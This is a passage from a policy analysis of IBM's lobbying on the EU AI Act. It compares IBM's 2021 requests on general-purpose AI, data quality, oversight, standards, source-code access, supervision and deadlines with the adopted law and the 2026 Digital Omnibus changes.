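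The Council's text did not fully match IBM's position. IBM had argued that its products were not AI systems, while the Council described such tools as AI systems without an intended purpose. Its examples were functions such as speech recognition and translation, and it is unclear whether an empty workspace like Watson Studio would have qualified. The Council was also stricter with customers. An employer would have become a provider just by using a general chatbot to rank CVs.

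There is also no good evidence that IBM caused the change. Eighteen member states had sent the Slovenian Presidency written contributions on the draft, and the resemblance to IBM's request could mean that several people had noticed the same gap.

The exemption did not last. In May 2022 the French Presidency proposed a separate title on general-purpose systems. In the proposed text, the Council of the European Union (2022) defined these as systems that their provider intends to perform "generally applicable functions", whether or not they are open source. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the French wanted providers of these systems to carry out their own conformity assessments, under lighter rules than those for high-risk systems. Minutes the group obtained show that some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act.

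In December 2022 the Council agreed that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, but left the Commission to work out which ones in a later implementing act. The decision was unpopular. Bitkom (2022), a German digital industry association, said that such a central question should not be left to the EU's administration.

### The lobbying study

Corporate Europe Observatory saw the deferral as a win for large technology companies in its report *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published soon afterward in February 2023. The group obtained documents through freedom of information requests and interviewed about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. It also searched a database of 35,287 meetings with lobbyists, reported by members of the European Parliament, for those whose descriptions mentioned AI or Parliament's special committee on it.

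They found 1,012 meetings with 551 lobbyists. Companies had 391 of the meetings and trade associations had 174, together 56% of the total. Civil society groups had 130, and universities, think tanks and research institutes had 127. Google had the most meetings (28), followed by the consumer organisation BEUC (18) and Microsoft (14).

The data have serious gaps. Only the members leading work on a bill for their political groups had to report meetings, and some did so only after the researchers contacted them. Parliamentary assistants, who often draft the amendments, did not have to report theirs. The Council, which wrote the exemption, has no comparable data. The keyword search also counts meetings on any AI topic, and a count of meetings can't show who influenced whom. The documents are better evidence on that point because they show what the companies asked for.

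IBM is not in the table of the ten most active lobbyists. The lowest-ranked organisations in the table had nine meetings each, so IBM had at most eight under its own name, though trade associations may also have represented it. The report names IBM only once, as one of the companies represented on the Commission's High-Level Expert Group. The report is therefore evidence about an industry campaign for something IBM had also requested, not about IBM's own lobbying.

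### Separate rules for models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the debate moved from tools to the large models behind them. *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 follow-up, describes how Parliament's position changed. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. By June, Parliament had settled on separate duties for "foundation models", which people can adapt to many tasks. Under Article 28b of Parliament's text, makers of these models would have to address reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, among other things. Makers of generative models would also have to summarise their use of copyrighted training data.

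France, Germany and Italy resisted any such rules that autumn, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of one meeting. The final law still contains a general article on supply chains and a chapter on general-purpose AI models. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) explains how the two fit together.

Article 25 covers firms that supply tools, services, components or models for a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must set out in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give, while respecting trade secrets. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. For a workspace like Watson Studio, this is close to what IBM described in its commentary, where the customer is the provider and the toolmaker cooperates, except that cooperation is now an obligation.

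The law now regulates suppliers of pre-trained models, whom IBM's 2021 wording would have exempted entirely. Makers of general-purpose AI models must document their models and give firms that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Makers of open-source models don't have to give those firms this information unless the models pose "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Makers of models that pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

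The Commission's guidelines also use computing power to decide whether a model is general-purpose, with a rough threshold of 10²³ operations. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the vendor used 3 × 10²³ operations, the integrator would need more than 10²³ to count as a model provider. Further training that took 10²⁰ operations would be about 0.03% of the original compute, so the integrator would remain the provider of the hiring system but would not take over the vendor's duties for the model.

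Meyers and colleagues doubt that computing power is a good measure of risk, because developers can now make small models very capable by training them on the outputs of larger ones. IBM could also have objected to a compute threshold on principle, because it regulates the technology and not its use.

### IBM's later position

IBM seems to have kept its general view while adapting to the new rules. In May 2023 Christina Montgomery told a US Senate subcommittee that law should govern specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM's role in the European negotiations that year is harder to trace. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes papers that Google, Microsoft and Meta sent to governments during the talks, but does not mention IBM.

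In 2025 IBM signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the duties for model makers. By then IBM was publishing its own language models, called Granite, so the duties applied to it directly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, while Meta refused. Signing shows that IBM was willing to comply in the way the code describes, but it is weak evidence that IBM had come to favour the duties, because they were already law.

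### Dividing the duties better

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, proposes dividing duties according to who controls the relevant part of the system, who can foresee the harm, who can prevent it, and who benefits. IBM's argument relied almost entirely on control, particularly control over how the system is used.

The vendor controls the training data and can repair the model, so control and capability both support holding it responsible for the language fault in the hiring tool. Foreseeability supports holding the vendor responsible for bias in general and the integrator responsible for its effects on hiring. All three firms benefit, so benefit is the least useful of Teichmann's four principles. The principles are a good checklist, but they don't establish which should take priority when they conflict.

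Meyers and colleagues would instead divide duties according to whether a system has gone on sale. Before it does, they think it makes sense for one firm to have the main responsibility, so that several firms do not repeat the same checks. Afterwards, they would require every firm in the chain to share what the others need to resolve problems. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, but the proposal does not appear to favour them, because it would add to such companies' duties.

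They also identify a gap in the present law. Suppose the employer discovers that its tool has been discriminating against non-native speakers and that this amounts to a serious incident. The employer must tell the integrator and the authorities. But the AI Act doesn't specifically require either firm to tell the vendor, or a vendor who finds out to warn other integrators using the same model.

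## What compliance should demand, who checks it and when it starts

IBM's remaining requests dealt with the practical questions a company faces once it knows that it is the provider of a high-risk system: how good its data must be, what an inspector may look at and when the duties begin.

### Data "free of errors"

Draft Article 10(3) required the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. IBM called parts of this "rather generic" and said error-free data was "impossible" to achieve.

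IBM was right about the errors. Suppose the integrator in the hiring example has 50,000 past applications and 2% of them, or 1,000, are mislabeled, such as "rejected" for someone who turned the job down. Checking every label a second time might cut the number to 250, but nobody could guarantee that none remained, and on a literal reading a single wrong label would put the provider in breach.

IBM pointed out that draft Article 9 already required providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art" when managing risk. If the Commission meant this to limit the data requirement too, IBM wanted the law to make that clear. IBM suggested requiring data to be relevant, representative and "appropriately vetted for errors and completeness in accordance with industry ...".

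This wording is too weak. A company that vets its data, finds the 1,000 wrong labels and trains on them anyway has arguably complied, because the wording requires a check but no particular result. "Industry standards" is also ambiguous. If IBM meant harmonised standards, the public keeps some control, because the Commission assesses those before they gain legal effect. If IBM meant common practice, industry would set its own bar. An error rate of 2% would be lawful if most vendors tolerated it, even if a second check would cost little. IBM treated "state of the art" and "consistent with industry standards" as equivalent, but the state of the art can be well ahead of what most firms do.

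There was also not much of a standard to refer to. As late as June 2025, Davenport (2025), who led the working group writing the European standard on data, was asking in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* for more input on how to govern data sets over their lifetime and for help with measures of bias.

*Article 10*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the law, gives the adopted wording, which requires data to be "sufficiently representative" and "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for the intended purpose. This keeps accuracy as the goal and measures effort against what is possible rather than what is customary. Article 8(1) now also requires providers to take the state of the art into account across all the high-risk requirements, which is roughly the clarification IBM wanted. The Commission's non-binding summary of Article 10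 still describes the data as "free of errors" without qualification.

Accurate data can still produce a discriminatory system. The hiring tool's penalty for career gaps came from an accurate record of biased decisions, so neither the draft's ban on errors nor IBM's vetting would have caught it. Article 10(2) separately requires providers to look for harmful biases in their data and take measures against them.

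### Overseers who "fully understand"

Under draft Article 14(4)(a), the people overseeing a high-risk system should be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. IBM called this impossible in practice, "since a developer cannot guarantee what a user will understand".

But the draft, as quoted in *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021), required oversight measures to "enable" people to understand the system, "as appropriate to the circumstances", not to guarantee that they would. On that paper's interpretation, part of the task is for engineers to describe accurately what the system can and cannot do. A developer can do this even if the reader understands little of the description.

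IBM would have done better to object to the word "fully", because even the people who train a large neural network don't fully understand its limits.

The AI Act requires less. Overseers must be able to "properly understand" the "relevant" capacities and limitations, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. In the hiring example, the integrator must explain that the tool is unreliable for non-native speakers, and the employer must find a recruiter who can understand the warning and overrule the ranking. This split is sensible because the integrator can't control whom the employer puts in charge.

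IBM's argument about guarantees reappeared in 2026, applied to a different duty, AI literacy. The original Article 4 required companies to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires only measures to support such knowledge and says companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". It did not change the oversight rules in Article 14.

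### Who writes the technical rules

Phrases such as "sufficiently representative" don't specify what an engineer should measure, so the law relies on harmonised standards for the detail. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard, committees of experts write it, and the Commission assesses it. If the Commission then publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system meeting the standard complies with the matching legal requirement. Common specifications create the same presumption, but the Commission writes them itself.

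Draft Article 41 let the Commission adopt common specifications whenever no harmonised standard existed or it considered the existing ones inadequate, so it could have bypassed the standards bodies. IBM wanted the Commission to request a standard first, and to step in only if the "resulting harmonised standards" were inadequate and did not address specific safety or fundamental rights concerns.

IBM gave no reason for this order, but a decent one is that companies already know how to work with standards, and standards committees have technical expertise that the Commission may lack. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a brief from Sweden's trade board, says harmonised standards have long been the main tool for showing compliance with EU product law. It also acknowledges that late standards leave companies with uncertainty and higher costs.

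IBM's wording does not cover the case where no standard is produced, because the Commission would then have no "resulting" standard to find insufficient. The table shows when the Commission could act under each version.

| Situation | Draft Act | IBM's wording | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Commission has not requested a standard | Yes | No | No |
| The standards bodies refuse the request | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
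| The standards bodies miss the deadline | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |
| The standard neglects fundamental rights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act therefore adopts IBM's sequence and closes the gap. It also adds a condition to every "yes" in the last column. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission must neither have published a reference to a standard covering the requirement nor expect to publish one within a reasonable period. If the Commission approves a standard that later proves weak, it apparently can't use Article 41 to fix it. IBM's version would have allowed such a fix.

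A common complaint about putting standards first is that small firms are under-represented in the bodies that write them. Experts typically join through their national standards body, and the work takes years, which is far easier for a company of IBM's size than for a start-up with ten employees. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40* says only that balanced representation, "in particular SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises), "should be encouraged". Common specifications would not obviously solve this, because the advisory forum that the Commission must consult before adopting them lets small firms comment but not vote.

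CEN and CENELEC missed their deadlines, so the Commission may well have had the power to act. MLex reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that it was not considering this. One possible reason is a recital, available on Springlex, under which the Commission should consider whether a standard is late because the subject is technically complex.

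### Source code

Draft Article 64(2) gave market surveillance authorities a way to obtain a system's source code. IBM wanted the provision deleted, arguing that disclosure would endanger trade secrets and go against established practice in international digital trade. It also believed authorities did not need source code to do their job.

IBM didn't mention that the draft already set conditions on access to source code. According to slides on the draft from the Council of the EU, the authority had to make a reasoned request, and access had to be necessary to assess whether the system complied. If source code really is never necessary for that assessment, no authority could have met the second condition. The slides also describe the rule as consistent with ongoing international negotiations on protecting source code, which is hard to reconcile with IBM's point about trade.

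For systems that learn from data, IBM was mostly right that inspectors don't need the source code. The code that trains a model to rank CVs may be a few hundred ordinary lines, while any penalty for career gaps would be in the numbers the model has learned. An inspector would find it faster by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap. But code matters for the hand-written parts around a model, such as a filter that discards applications before the model scores them. It also matters if the software behaves differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution during them, which ordinary testing is poorly suited to catching.

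The AI Act keeps the power to access source code but makes it a last resort. Under the European Commission's *Article 74*, paragraph 13, the authority must first have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documents, or have found those checks insufficient. Confidentiality rules cover whatever it obtains. This seems a fair answer to IBM's worry about trade secrets, and better than removing the power.

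Paragraph 12 may matter more in practice. It gives authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, without requiring them to try other means first. For a machine-learning system, the documentation and data can reveal more than the code. Neither paragraph mentions a model's weights, so it is unclear whether "source code" includes them.

The Digital Omnibus extended the power to the AI Office, part of the Commission, for the systems it supervises. The AI Office can demand information by binding decision and enforce the demand with daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover.

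### One law and 27 contact points

IBM complained that each member state could have its own authority, "with no single point of contact", and thought this inconsistent with a harmonised law. It didn't say whether it wanted one contact in each country or one for the whole EU. Under the draft, each state would already name a supervisory authority as the contact point for the Commission, and Recital 77 made that authority the official contact for the public too. IBM's complaint therefore makes more sense as a call for an EU-wide contact.

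A single regulator for the whole EU would spare companies 27 interpretations of the same rule, but a national authority knows the local language and labour law, which matters when a complaint concerns a warehouse shift or a rejected job application. In its explanatory memorandum to the draft, the Commission deliberately left the organisation of market surveillance to the member states.

The AI Act keeps one contact per country. Under Article 70, each state must name a market surveillance authority for the role, and a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes it as a contact for the public as well as for other authorities. In *Single Point of Contact*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, emphasises serving the AI Office and authorities in other countries. A company selling across the EU still has 27 contacts to deal with, at least on paper. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months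 after the governance rules began to apply, artificialintelligenceact.eu rated the choice of national authorities as clear in nine countries, partly clear in twelve and unclear in six. Austria had not yet appointed its market surveillance authority.

The Digital Omnibus went further towards a single regulator, but only for some systems. The AI Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The exceptions include regulated products, critical infrastructure and courts.

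If IBM sold a hiring tool built on its own Granite model, the AI Office would supervise IBM, but if an integrator built the same tool on Granite, national authorities would supervise the integrator. In both cases, the employer using the tool would answer to a national authority. The new arrangement therefore gives companies like IBM much of the simplicity they might have wanted, while their smaller customers still have to deal with different authorities in different countries.

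### Was 24 months too short?

Under draft Article 85(2), the law would have applied 24 months after it entered into force. IBM said more time would be needed to write standards and to hire and train staff at the "notified bodies", the organisations that check certain products before sale. It cited the EU's experience with medical devices. The EU had given that industry three years to prepare for its 2017 regulation and then added a fourth during the pandemic.

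A shortage of notified bodies would have a narrower effect than a shortage of standards, which affects almost everyone. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need one of these outside assessors, so a lack of them would not delay a system that ranks CVs.

Lawmakers initially kept the 24 months for Annex III and allowed 36 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus then moved both dates.

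| High-risk system | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the Digital Omnibus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 (24 months) | 2 December 2027 (40 months) |
| Regulated product or its safety component | 2 August 2027 (36 months) | 2 August 2028 (48 months) |

IBM's forecast about standards was accurate. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, records that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The others, including the one on data, were still under development.

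Parliament approved the postponement on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The vote is a poor measure of opinion on the delay, because the same package banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. The Council of the EU adopted the regulation on 29 June. The two institutions signed it on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start.

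Parliament defended the delay as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. The regulation's recitals add that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the old date risked increasing costs significantly. This case is reasonable because, without standards, each provider would have had to guess what "sufficiently representative" means, and in several countries it was unclear which authority would check its interpretation.

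Digital-rights groups, including EDRi, attacked the package as a rollback of protections. One argument on their side is that standards are optional. The duties have been public since 2024, and a company can test its hiring tool for bias without waiting for a committee to define the test. Companies that benefit from a delay can also send experts to the committees whose late work was used to justify it, which gives those companies a conflict of interest. There is no good evidence that anyone delayed the work on purpose.

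A bigger problem is that the delay may be permanent for some products. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to the recitals, a single unit sold in time covers later units of the same model. A CV ranker first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, while an identical product launched in January 2028 would have to comply. Only systems meant for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Most software changes often, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Still, lawmakers could have postponed the rules without extending the exemption to hiring tools launched during the extra sixteen months.

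IBM had asked for more time and for tighter limits on common specifications, the one instrument that might have made extra time unnecessary. Its wording would apparently have required the Commission to keep waiting for standards from CEN and CENELEC. The adopted law allowed the Commission to write common specifications instead, but it chose to wait. The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready. If the data standard is still missing in December 2027, providers will have to work from the text of Article 10, unless the Commission writes its own specifications first.
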